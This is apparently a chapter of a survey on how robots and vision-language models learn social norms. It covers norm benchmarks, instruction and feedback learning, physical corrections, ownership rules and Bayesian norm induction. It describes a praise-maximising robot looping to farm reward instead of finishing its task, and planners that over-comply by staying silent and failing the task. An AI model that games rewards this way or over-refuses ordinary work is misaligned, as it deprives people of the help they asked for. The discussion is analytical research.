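A model can output either an intermediate guide or an action. ViLAM produces an attention map that highlights where a robot can move acceptably. RT-2, developed mainly for handling objects, outputs robot actions as text tokens. SocialNav, from the previous section, comes close to outputting actions, since it produces points on a path. A model's speed matters more the closer its output is to motor commands. Cai and colleagues report that vision-language models take between hundreds of milliseconds and several seconds to answer, while local navigation often needs updating about ten times a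 second. They consider systems that leave fast control to a conventional planner among the most practical for now.

A model can also write down the norm that seems to apply and pass that sentence to a planner that takes text as input. This helps only if the model picks the right norm and the planner follows it.

### NormAct: the same task with and without a hint

*NormAct*, which tests agents without telling them the norm, has 550 simulated scenarios, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In every scenario, the agent can reach its goal by either following or breaking the norm. The image shows evidence that the norm applies, and the researchers checked that at least one sequence of actions reaches the goal while following the norm.

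The planner gets a first-person view and a second image in which the objects are numbered. It responds with actions from a fixed list, such as moving to an object, speaking to someone, knocking on a door or waiting. Only these actions are scored, so a planner gets no credit for explaining that queue-jumping is rude if it still jumps the queue.

Each scenario comes with three levels of hint. At the first level of the road-crossing task, for example, the planner receives only the instruction to go to a bin on the other side of the road. The second level adds a reminder to follow traffic rules, and the third includes an instruction to use the crosswalk. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, and published the results in June 2026.

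| Hint | Norm followed (%) | Joint success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 20.3 |
| General reminder | 43.9 | 34.5 |
| The rule itself | 63.8 | 50.6 |

Without a hint, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, so their low compliance wasn't simply due to an inability to do the tasks. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they reached the goal but broke the norm on the way.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Planners moved politely around a person in their way in 38% of trials without a hint and 97% when told the rule. Stating the rule about keeping out of a private bedroom raised compliance from 0.7% to 71.3%. But stating the rule about crosswalks made almost no difference (37.3% against 38.7%), so some failures must have other causes, such as difficulty planning the route.

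Without a hint, no planner put the mop back after cleaning the floor or washed the dish after eating the bread. In both tasks the polite act comes after the goal is met, and the planner decides when to stop, so the planners may have stopped once the requested job was done.

Hints can also make a planner too cautious. In one task, a lost visitor has to ask for directions without interrupting people who are talking. Stating the rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but joint success fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. The visitor only had to speak to someone to reach the goal, so the planners apparently avoided interrupting by not speaking at all. Joint success is the better measure because a robot can comply with a norm without attempting its task.

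### Knowing a norm and noticing that it applies

The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro three more kinds of help in the same scenarios.

One was a set of general norms from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 norms that Ziems and colleagues published in 2023. Each entry labels a behaviour in a given setting as expected, normal or taboo, sometimes with conditions about who is involved. The system searched the collection using the task, the location and the visible objects, and gave the planner the five best matches.

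Another kind of help was a description of the relevant facts without a rule. In the road-crossing task, the planner was told that a marked crossing was visible between it and its destination. The last kind came from NormPredictor, a small vision-language model that takes the image and generates a short note about the evidence and the norm.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached (%) | Norm followed (%) | Joint success (%) |
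|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| General norms from NormBank | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| General reminder | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Note from NormPredictor | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| Relevant facts | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| The rule itself | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |

Describing the facts without stating the rule raised Gemini 3 Pro's compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%, nearly as high as stating the rule did. The model must therefore have known most of these norms already. The same facts were also in the image, but the model usually failed to notice that one of the many things in view should change its plan. A care robot might likewise be able to answer any question about television etiquette and still ignore the lit screen while planning a delivery.

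This interpretation needs some qualification, because whoever wrote the descriptions had to decide which facts mattered and so did most of the noticing for the planner. The description for the bedroom task even tells the planner to consider whether it should enter. But that task accounts for only 50 of the 550 scenarios, and compliance would still be 58% if all 50 counted as violations.

The weak result for NormBank is harder to interpret because nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant. The search may have failed to find the right norm, or the planner may have ignored it. Other evidence suggests that strong models gain little from general norms. *RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave models documents on social norms to consult while they judged a robot's behaviour. GPT-5.5 scored 72.4 without the documents and 72.2 with them, while the much weaker Doubao-Seed-1.6-Flash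 improved from 60.3 to 69.2.

NormPredictor is closer to something a robot could use, since no person has to describe the scene. It named the right norm in 67.3% of scenarios, but its training covered every norm in the test, with 100 artificial images for each of the same eleven tasks. Correct answers also didn't guarantee good behaviour. In the bedroom task, 94% of its notes were correct, yet joint success was only 16%.

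### Is it a problem of eyesight?

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that when a planner misses a norm, the cause is usually something other than misreading the image. It contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about short first-person videos. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the model has to weigh helping against staying safe. The model picks the best of five actions, then the best justification, and marks which actions are sensible.

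The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the justification right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. The researchers reviewed models' reasoning on 100 tasks and attributed less than a quarter of the errors to perception. In most errors, the model had correctly recognized what was in the video but misjudged what was appropriate.

Examples seem to help more than general rules. GPT-4o's score rose from 39.8% to 49.2% when Rezaei and colleagues gave it the five most similar cases from the rest of their collection, but only to 41.3% with randomly chosen cases. A similar case probably points the model to the detail that matters, as the descriptions in NormAct did.

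Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, removed vision from the test. Their dataset, SNIC, consists of 9,000 written scenes in which someone makes an ambiguous request. For example, if there is a clean spatula and a dirty one, a robot asked for "the spatula" should hand the clean one to someone who is cooking, but probably the dirty one to someone who is washing up.

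In SNIC, GPT-4.1 chose the expected object in 57.0% of scenes. Adding a formal description of the scene barely changed this (59.6%), but adding a list of the norms as well raised it to 99.6%. In NormAct, a plain statement of the facts was enough, but it contained only the relevant facts. SNIC's descriptions list all the objects in the scene, so the model has to work out which of their properties matter.

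Another, simpler explanation for the result is that the list of norms may have taught GPT-4.1 more about which of several reasonable answers the researchers expected than about etiquette. Abrams and colleagues built their 9,000 scenes from 51 questions that they had first put to people, who could select more than one object. According to the published figures, about half of people's answers included only the expected object.

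### The most recent scores

*RobotEQ* (May 2026) is closer to a robot's own decisions. It pairs 2,035 images, most of them computer-generated, with possible robot behaviours that a model must judge proper or improper. The main score, macro-F1, averages performance on the two classes, so a model can't do well by approving everything. In a second task, the model chooses acceptable places or paths marked on the image. All the models did worse than people on this task too, and the commercial models lost most of their lead over the open ones.

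GPT-5.5, the best model at judging behaviour, was sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. It approved of a pharmacy robot shouting at a child who was reaching for dangerous medicine, but the annotators wanted a gentler response. It also objected to a robot closing the bedroom door of a man who was changing his clothes.

*RobotEQ-Video* (Che, Lian and colleagues, 2026) replaced the still images with more than 2,000 videos, mostly six to ten seconds long, and tested 48 models in September 2026.

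| Benchmark and measure | Date | Best model | Its score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoNormia, action and justification | 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.7 | 92.4 |
| RobotEQ, macro-F1 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 73.9 | 89.6 |
| RobotEQ-Video, average of four measures | September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5 | 86.9 |

The gap between models and people is smaller in the newer results, but the three benchmarks use different questions and measures, so the table doesn't show how fast models are improving. Newer models don't always score higher. On RobotEQ, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71.5, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 73.2. All of these scores date from September 2026 or earlier, so later models may do better.

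Che and colleagues also tested a method that might help with noticing. For 400 of the videos, they used a video generator to show what would probably happen if the robot carried out the proposed action. The judging model's judgments improved when it received both the original and generated videos. In the common room, a generated video could show the robot blocking six people's view of the programme they were watching, which would be much harder to overlook than a lit screen in the corner of an image.

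### What a multiple-choice score leaves untested

Asking a model whether an act is proper gives it a hint to consider propriety. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored about 71 on *RobotEQ*, where guessing would give roughly 50. They were also two of the three planners that followed the norm in only 24.7% of *NormAct* trials without a hint. The scenes were different, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, someone who saw only the *RobotEQ* score could easily overestimate how well these models would behave without being prompted to consider propriety.

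Multiple-choice questions also list the considerate option among the answers, whereas a robot in a real room has to generate that option itself and then carry it out at a suitable speed and distance. "Go behind the chairs" is the right answer in the common room, but a robot that squeezes past at full speed with two centimetres to spare will still annoy people.

These scores also usually count every mistake equally. Frightening a child and failing to offer someone a tissue each count as one wrong answer, although communities forbid some acts much more strongly than others.

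The images may also be clearer than those from a robot's camera. Fang, Lian and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested performed worse when the images had fisheye distortion, in some cases much worse. Fisheye lenses are common on robots because they capture a wide view, and the Spot in *From Obstacles to Etiquette* used one.

The human scores also need careful interpretation, because Che and colleagues removed any action on which their annotators did not clearly agree. This gives the test a reliable answer key, but it also raises the human score and leaves out contested cases. A robot in a care home would most need to recognise that it should ask someone in those contested cases.

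### Whose norms the models and benchmarks contain

A benchmark's answer key reflects the people who wrote it. *EgoNormia*'s annotators were all from the United States. To avoid mixing cultures, *RobotEQ-Video* used videos of Chinese people and eight Chinese annotators, all students familiar with this kind of robot. The annotators for the original RobotEQ had advanced degrees and a background in AI, and Fang, Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the group lacked cultural diversity.

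A high score on RobotEQ-Video therefore shows that a model largely agrees with a small group of Chinese students. It is weak evidence that the model knows what eighty-year-olds in another country expect from a robot in their home. Comparing a model's scores on the American and Chinese benchmarks wouldn't show which country's norms it follows, because the questions differ. To find that out, researchers would have to ask people in many places about the same scenes, as the survey of 90 societies described earlier did for everyday behaviour.

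The training data for robots has similar limits. Cai and colleagues point out that SCAND comes from a single city and may reflect local habits of movement. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, GPT-4o's choices also shape the training data. Fang, Xiao and colleagues describe their model as a stand-in for the average person, but they did not test which population that average represents. Norms of movement vary between places, so a robot that applies the same norm everywhere will be wrong in some of them. Cai and colleagues suggest that such systems should represent this uncertainty instead of always settling on one interpretation.

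The average person's opinion is probably good enough to teach a robot not to block the television, since most people who own one dislike that. It doesn't help with a local norm, such as keeping away from the chair by the door. NormGym tests norms of this kind, which are absent from any training data. Even a model that detected everything in the room would have no basis for keeping the robot away from that chair until somebody in the home told it to or objected.

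## Teaching a robot by instruction, feedback and physical correction

Suppose the robot heads for the chair by the door just before supper. A care assistant can tell it to wait elsewhere, say "no", or push it away. In each case she is teaching on purpose, unlike most of the people whose walks a robot copies, but the robot still has to work out what she meant.

### How people choose to teach

In the experiment reported in *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), people taught a simulated robot how to behave in a healthcare setting. The robot proposed actions, and the teacher could instruct it or evaluate those proposals. Most earlier systems accept only one of these methods, but 89.5% of the teachers used both. They switched between them depending on how hard the task was, what the robot had just done and how much it seemed to have learned. *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically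 Choose Their Strategies* (Chi and Malle, 2023) adds another factor, the teacher's growing trust in the robot.

An instruction such as "go behind the chairs" specifies the right action, while feedback such as "no" only rates the action the robot chose. A robot that accepts only instructions or only feedback will miss part of what most people try to teach it.

### Praise and blame as messages

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that people praise an action to tell the learner that it is worth doing, so the learner should treat praise as information. In their view, a robot misreads its teacher if it converts "good" into +1 and "no" into −1 and maximises the total, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

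The difference matters when a task has several steps. Suppose the care assistant praises the robot for each of three steps along the passage behind the chairs, and the robot earns a point each time. If she ignores it when it backs up, it can repeat the steps and earn three more points. A robot that maximises praise will go back and forth behind the chairs and never deliver the parcel. Researchers call this a *positive reward cycle*. The assistant could break the cycle by scolding every backward step severely enough to cancel the praise, but she would first have to notice it.

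Researchers can also use these loops to test how people teach. Someone who thinks of praise as an incentive should avoid creating a loop, or remove it once the learner exploits it. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports three sets of experiments with virtual dogs. Participants judged single actions, trained a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve, or trained real learning algorithms, some of which maximised reward. In all three, people strongly tended to use feedback as communication. In an earlier experiment of this kind, described in the 2017 paper, virtually everyone rewarded the dog for each stretch of the correct path. Some dogs went back to collect more rewards, and people kept rewarding them.

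A learner that treats feedback as communication asks which behaviour the teacher probably has in mind:

P(target | feedback) ∝ P(target) × P(feedback | actions, target)

Here "target" is the behaviour the teacher wants. Suppose the robot starts by assigning a 50% probability each to "go behind the chairs" and "either way is fine". It assumes that the assistant objects to 90% of wrong actions and, by mistake, to 10% of acceptable ones. After she objects once to the front path, the probability of "go behind the chairs" rises to 90%. A second objection raises it to 98.8%.

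Incentives also stop working when the teacher leaves. Ho and colleagues give the example of a girl whose father praises her for sharing toys. If she shares only to get the praise, she has no reason to share when he is away. Similarly, a robot that leaves the chair free only to avoid a scolding could take it when the assistant is off duty. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) propose training an internal reward model on social feedback, so that it can guide the learner when nobody is there.

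The evidence about teachers comes largely from virtual dogs on a path with one correct route, so it is weak evidence of how often residents would correct a real robot. Silence is also hard to interpret, because some trainers withhold feedback on purpose to communicate something. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) therefore designed two learning algorithms that take the trainer's teaching strategy into account. In a care home, silence could mean that residents approve of the robot's behavior or that they aren't watching it.

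### Combining instructions and scores

Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, built a learner that accepts both instructions and scores. The robot has a reward function with adjustable weights w, and from it computes π(a | s; w), the probability of taking action a in state s. It then adjusts the weights to increase

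Σ log π(a_instructed | s; w) + Σ f · log π(a_taken | s; w)

The first sum covers the instructions, so each instruction makes the named action more likely. The second sum covers the teacher's scores, f. A positive score makes the action more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely. The robot does not try to accumulate scores, so it gains nothing by going back and forth to get more positive ones.

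In the earlier television example, an instruction changes the robot's behaviour more than a score does. With a penalty of 0.5 per metre and no penalty yet for blocking the screen, the robot takes the front path with a probability of 88%. If the assistant says "go behind the chairs", one update with a step size of 1 raises the blocking penalty from 0 to 0.88. If she instead gives the front path a score of −1, the penalty rises to only 0.12, so she would have to score the path about −7 to match the instruction. The update from a score of −1 equals the probability the robot gave the other path, so it is smallest when the robot is most likely to take the wrong path.

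Hsiung and colleagues tested the learner in a grid of 50 cells, some of them in prohibited rooms, with computer programs as teachers. Robots that received both instructions and scores mostly reached the goal and rarely entered the prohibited rooms. More instructions tended to reduce violations, and more scores tended to help the robot reach its goal. The best compromise was 70% instructions and 30% scores.

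How the teacher chose the scores mattered more than the mixture. Some simulated teachers scored each action by its long-term consequences, assuming the robot kept behaving as it currently did. Under these teachers, far-sighted robots reached the goal but committed many violations, while short-sighted robots committed few but hardly ever reached it. Robots did much better with teachers who judged only the latest action and assumed good behaviour afterwards, because the robots treated every score as a judgement of what they had just done.

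A follow-up, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), let teachers say which rooms were acceptable instead of how to move through each one. This made the robot learn faster and perform better, presumably because one remark covered many steps.

### Storing a stated norm

People also teach by stating general rules, such as "You shouldn't park in front of the television." Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a system that turns such a sentence into a *norm frame*, a record with four slots:

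- the context, such as a bus
- the behaviour, such as eating
- the evaluation, which is obligatory, optional or impermissible
- the prevalence, on a scale from "never" to "continuously".

"You should not steal" expresses an evaluation, and "People sometimes steal" expresses prevalence. A care robot that stores these in separate slots could record both that the residents object to people crossing in front of the television and that the staff often do it.

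The system represents uncertainty with Dempster–Shafer theory, which can leave some weight unassigned to any specific evaluation. Each statement puts a weight of 0.9 on the evaluation it expresses and leaves the other 0.1 open to all of them. *Belief* in an evaluation is the weight that directly supports it, and *plausibility* is all the weight that does not contradict it. If the robot has heard nothing, every evaluation has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

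Suppose one resident says "Don't cross" and another says "You may cross." The system combines the two statements by multiplying their weights. It discards the product of the two 0.9s, 0.81, because they are assigned to contradictory conclusions. This leaves 0.09 for impermissible (0.9 × 0.1), 0.09 for optional and 0.01 unassigned. Dividing each by their total, 0.19, gives the third row of this table.

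| Statements heard | Belief that crossing is impermissible | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One "don't" | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| One "don't", one "you may" | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Two "don't", one "you may" | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The robot can therefore tell disagreement from ignorance. The last row shows a problem, though. By default, the system accepts a norm when the average of belief and plausibility reaches 0.9, so a two-to-one vote is enough. The calculation treats the residents as witnesses to a single fact, one of whom must be mistaken. But if a third of them really don't mind, the norm is weaker than if everyone objected, and the robot should remember that.

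Olson and Forbus tested the system on 100 sentences that stated norms or described common behaviour and 135 that did neither. It built a frame for each of the 100 and, wrongly, for four of the others. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. They tested whether the system's beliefs matched what it had been told, not whether those beliefs were desirable. The system handled only simple contexts, mainly locations, so it could not yet store a context like "while people are watching".

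### "That's mine!"

Most objections are less explicit than a stated rule. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug when someone says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot learns that the mug belongs to Casey and that it should not pick up this mug because Casey owns it.

Their system stores these as three kinds of record: the probability that each person owns each object, a list of what the robot may do with particular objects, and general rules, such as a ban on throwing away anything that somebody owns. If the system estimates a 75% probability that somebody owns a wallet, there is a 75% probability that this rule forbids throwing it away. The robot obeys the rule if that probability is above a threshold that the user has set.

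The robot can also reason backwards from an objection to an owner, using Bayes' rule:

P(Casey's | forbidden) = P(forbidden | Casey's) × P(Casey's) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot assigns a 30% probability to a cup being Casey's, and Casey's ownership would be its only reason not to throw the cup away. The probability it assigns to someone objecting is then also 0.3. If somebody does object, the formula gives 1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, so the robot concludes that the cup is Casey's. But if the cup is red and another rule already protects red objects, the robot would expect an objection whoever owned it. The formula then gives 1 × 0.3 / 1 = 0.3, so the probability that the cup is Casey's stays at 30%.

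An unexpected objection could also mean that the rules themselves are wrong. As a heuristic, Tan and colleagues have the robot look for new rules if more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with the current rules. Otherwise the robot keeps its rules and revises its estimate of who owns what.

In a simulation with 20 blocks, three owners and three hidden rules, the robot had to throw away every block that the rules allowed, and received a correction after each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. In a second task, collecting the blocks, the figures were 6.3 and 8.75.

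In a filmed demonstration, a real robot running the system tried to discard a red object, and the user said "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot then left the other red objects alone because it correctly predicted that they were his too. When a second user told it to throw one of them away, it refused and apologised. The second user then claimed to be the object's only owner and asked again, and the robot threw it away. In a care home, a resident could get rid of a neighbour's belongings in the same way, so the robot also needs a way to judge whose claims to accept.

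### Pushing the robot

A person who can reach the robot may find it easiest to move it. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, review earlier work in which Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues treat such a push as deliberate evidence about what the person wants. The robot compares the path it had planned with the path it takes after the push, and changes its reward weights:

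θ ← θ + η (f_corrected − f_planned)

As before, θ stands for the weights, f for the features of a path and η for the step size. The rule closely resembles the maximum-entropy update described earlier, except that the corrected path replaces the average demonstration and the robot's plan replaces the path it expected people to take.

Suppose the robot plans to take the 6 m front path and the care assistant pushes it onto the 10 m back path. The corrected path is 4 m longer but does not block the screen. With a step size of 0.1, the penalty per metre falls by 0.4 and the penalty for blocking rises by 0.1.

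| | Penalty per metre | Penalty for blocking | Front path, total | Back path, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| After one push | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| After two pushes | −0.3 | 0.2 | −1.6 | −3.0 |

The robot takes the path with the lower total, so after two pushes it goes behind the chairs. But it does so mainly because it now prefers long routes, so it will also go the long way round when the television is off and make needless detours elsewhere.

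In 2018, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed fixing this by updating only the feature that the person most likely meant to change. If the robot raises only the blocking penalty, this time by 1 per push, it goes behind the chairs after three pushes and still takes the front path when the television is off. The robot still has to guess the right feature. The screen and the cable are as hard to tell apart from a push as they were from watching people, but the assistant can say which one she meant.

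The robot may also have no feature for blocking a screen, in which case it will attribute the correction to something else. Wang and colleagues describe a method by Bobu and colleagues for such cases, in which the robot estimates how well its current features can explain a correction and gives less weight to corrections that they explain badly.

The timing of a correction is also informative. Wang and colleagues analysed recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm as it put shapes into coloured holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could grab the arm at any time. They believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following planned movements, some deliberately wrong. The researchers tried to infer the intended hole from where a person took hold of the arm and which way they first moved it. Adding the timing improved these estimates as long as the analysis left out corrections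 from the last tenth of the movement. Timing did not improve the estimates when the researchers used the place where the person let go, which was usually close to the hole.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied the order of events in 876 of these corrections. They assumed that the robot's behaviour seems steadily worse to the person until they step in, and that the corrected movement is better than the one it replaced. Comparisons from before the correction best predicted when people would step in, with an average error of about one second. Comparisons from after it worked particularly well for inferring the goal. When the researchers shuffled the order of the values leading up to a correction, the predictions got worse for five of the six models. They have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

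Etiquette often lacks the clear right answer that placing a shape in a hole has. In the common room, if a resident pushed the robot just as it turned into the gap, that would suggest the problem was the gap rather than the parcel. But a polite resident may tolerate the robot's behavior for a while before stepping in. In earlier work with the same recordings, people tended to step in sooner, sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent.

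### Choosing the better of two paths

People can also teach a robot before it arrives, by comparing examples of its behaviour. Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, developed a method of this kind called FAPL. Ten raters, all students or professionals in robotics, compared pairs of simulated path segments about 15 seconds long. They could prefer either segment or call them equal. From 1,500 such judgements, FAPL learned a reward function R that fits

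P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R(A) is the total reward over segment A. This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two paths to choose from. If nine out of ten raters prefer the back path in the television example, the penalty for blocking again comes out at 4.2. This time, though, the number reflects what people want from a robot instead of how they walk themselves.

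To save raters' time, FAPL selects the pairs whose outcome its current reward function predicts least confidently. It also shows raters a mixture of demonstrations and varied exploratory paths, because the random movements of an untrained robot are hard to judge. Raters can mark down a poor demonstration, so the robot does not have to treat every demonstration as correct.

In simulations with 15 pedestrians, the robot trained with FAPL spent 4.8% of its time within 0.3 m of somebody. A robot trained with SARL, an earlier method with a hand-written reward, spent 25.1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SARL, because its reward penalised only distances below 0.2 m, so the robot was not trained to stay 0.3 m away. Better evidence comes from a test in which ten people, with an average age of 22, walked around a real robot. Those who came close to it rated FAPL as more comfortable and more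 natural than SARL. One liked that the FAPL robot turned aside early to leave room.

A care home could combine comparisons made in advance with corrections on the spot. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* that different kinds of feedback might inform one another, but each may have its own biases.

### "Not here", "not now" or "never"

One of the residents calls out "Not there!" as the robot enters the gap in front of the television. The robot should obviously get out of the way, but it is less clear what it should do next week. Her words fit at least four rules, which lead to different behaviour in other situations:

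| What she may have meant | Same place, television off | Another room, people watching a screen | Same place, others watching, she is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not here | Avoid | Cross | Avoid |
| Not now, while people are watching | Cross | Avoid | Avoid |
| Never in front of a television | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid |
| Not in front of me | Cross | Cross | Cross |

For a robot that learns weights, the designer's choice of features largely determines how widely a lesson applies. A robot that raises the penalty for blocking a screen people are watching will apply the lesson to every such screen, whereas one that raises the penalty for the strip of floor in front of the screen will apply it only there, even when nobody is watching.

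Tan and colleagues' robot decides by comparing cases. It may narrow a stated rule to fit earlier examples but does not broaden it. The researchers justify this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may well mean "while I'm using it" and leave that unsaid because the situation makes it clear, but would have said so if they meant everybody's stuff.

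When somebody objects to an act without stating a rule, the robot searches for a rule that covers the act. It penalizes a rule only for forbidding acts it knows are permitted. After the first objection it may not know of any, so "never do this" fits as well as any narrower rule. The robot therefore needs examples of permitted acts as well as objections. In the block tests, it treated every uncorrected act as permitted. That is reasonable when a teacher checks everything, but a robot working unsupervised at night could conclude that it may do almost anything.

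Using pictures of everyday scenes, Malle and colleagues found that prohibitions carry over from one setting to another more often than prescriptions do. For example, "don't block people's view" makes sense in many more rooms than "go behind the chairs" does. A robot could reasonably start by applying what a teacher forbids more widely than what the teacher asks for.

The robot should also consider how bad a mistake would be. In the earlier delivery example, going round the chairs took 8 seconds longer and lost the robot 8 points. If breaking the norm loses it 20 points, the robot should go round whenever it estimates more than a 40% chance that crossing is forbidden. It would then follow the broad reading when obeying interferes little with its task, and the narrow one when obeying would stop it from helping someone. If it always chose the broadest reading, it would soon be unable to deliver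 anything.

More objections from the same resident would not help the robot learn whether the other five share her view. It has to find out how they react, including when a care assistant cuts across in front of them.

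## Inferring a local norm from how a community reacts

A robot in a care home can learn what residents object to by watching how they react to other people. For example, it can watch a care assistant walk in front of the television in the common room and listen for grumbling. This may be the only way for the robot to learn a norm that nobody thinks to mention.

The robot built by Tan and colleagues inferred the probable cause of people's objections, but only when they objected to its own actions. A robot that can also learn from objections to other people's actions has far more evidence, and can gather it without first doing something people object to.

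### When nobody objects

The absence of a reaction can also be evidence of a norm. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) defines a *sanctioning opportunity* as any situation in which one agent could punish another. It counts punishment as disapproval and inaction as approval. In the paper's example, a driver could honk at any car within earshot, so every moment without a honk is a small sign that the other driver is behaving acceptably.

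The simulated agents in this work receive a record of all these events. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved, and each agent has a built-in motive to punish behaviour it classifies as disapproved. In two simulated games where everyone does better if everyone contributes, groups of these agents developed norms that reduced free-riding.

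Reactions are easy to interpret in the simulation because agents show disapproval by firing a beam, and every agent learns of every shot. Real signals are less clear. Vinitsky and colleagues note that drivers also honk to warn of danger, and a resident who calls out as someone crosses may be worried about the cable.

### Rules as hypotheses

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, start with a list of possible norms. Their learner uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each one as it watches what others do:

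P(norm | behaviour) ∝ P(norm) × P(behaviour | norm)

The learner assumes that everyone else already knows the same norms and mostly follows them while pursuing their own goals. This saves it a lot of work estimating what each person believes about the norms. It can also pool its observations, so ten people walking behind the chairs provide ten pieces of evidence about one rule. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that the assumption can be false. Some of the ten, for example, may be visitors who are also guessing.

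To find P(behaviour | norm), the learner plans as if it were the person it is watching. For each candidate norm, it computes Q_norm(a), the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, less any penalty for breaking that norm. It then assumes

P(a | norm) ∝ exp(Q_norm(a))

This is the earlier maximum-entropy formula, applied to single actions instead of whole paths. Inverse reinforcement learning used it to estimate an unknown penalty, while rule induction uses it to compare rules from a list.

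In the earlier television example, 12% of people would go behind the chairs if blocking the screen didn't matter, and 90% would if blocking carried a penalty of 4.2. Seeing one person go behind the chairs therefore multiplies the odds that there is a norm by about 7.5 (0.90 / 0.12), and seeing one person cross in front divides them by about 9 (0.88 / 0.10). If the robot looks only at the routes people take, one care assistant who crosses in front because they are in a hurry can cancel out the evidence from a considerate visitor who goes behind.

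### Learning too many rules

Oldenburg and Tan tested the method in a simulated orchard beside a river. Agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms, one of which required agents in the cleaner role to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps, starting with a low probability for each of 68 candidate norms. The researchers ran each version of the experiment 13 times.

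By the end, the newcomer had learned 83% of the real norms on average, counting a norm as learned once its probability reached 95%. Earlier methods that learn habits by trial and error needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms the newcomer learned were real, and that share fell to 6% when the experienced agents followed just one norm.

After a quarter of the run, the newcomer had found only 25% of the real norms, but 47% of the norms it accepted were real. As it kept watching, it accepted more real norms but even more false ones.

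The newcomer inferred some of the false rules because certain situations never occurred. For example, the cleaner kept the river from ever getting more than 55% dirty, so the newcomer sometimes concluded that nobody may move when it is dirtier than that.

Other false rules overlapped with true ones. With 68 candidates there are about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets of norms, far too many to compare, so the learner updates each norm separately, as if no other norm existed. The same behaviour can then count as evidence for several similar rules.

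The newcomer also missed a real norm requiring farmers to pay the cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the newcomer's confidence in this norm averaged only 0.4.

In a further experiment, older agents "died" and newcomers replaced them. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations faded out even with lifespans of 600 steps. One reason is that each role had only two agents, so a newcomer had just one other agent to learn its duties from. The only robot in a care home has nobody in its own role to watch. It may see from others that crossing is unwelcome, but no one can show it whether a robot should announce itself at a bedroom door.

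### Adding the residents' reactions

Oldenburg and Tan left sanctions out of their experiments, though they point out that a sanction is evidence of a norm as well as a reason to comply. We can add reactions to the television example with invented numbers.

Suppose the robot considers three possibilities equally likely: there is no norm, nobody may cross while the set is on, or nobody may ever enter the front half of the room. It assumes that residents object to 60% of violations and to 5% of acceptable crossings, for instance because someone startled them.

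The robot then sees one person cross with the set off, and nobody objects. Another person crosses with the set on, and a resident complains. The robot multiplies each starting probability by the likelihood of each reaction, then divides by the total so the three results add up to 1.

| | No norm | Do not cross while the set is on | Never enter the front half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
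| Likelihood of silence, set off | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Likelihood of a complaint, set on | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability after both | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| After another silent crossing, set off | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.14 |

The complaint makes "no norm" unlikely but doesn't favour either rule, since the crossing broke both. The lack of reaction to the crossings with the set off separates the two rules. A robot that learned only from complaints would still consider them equally likely.

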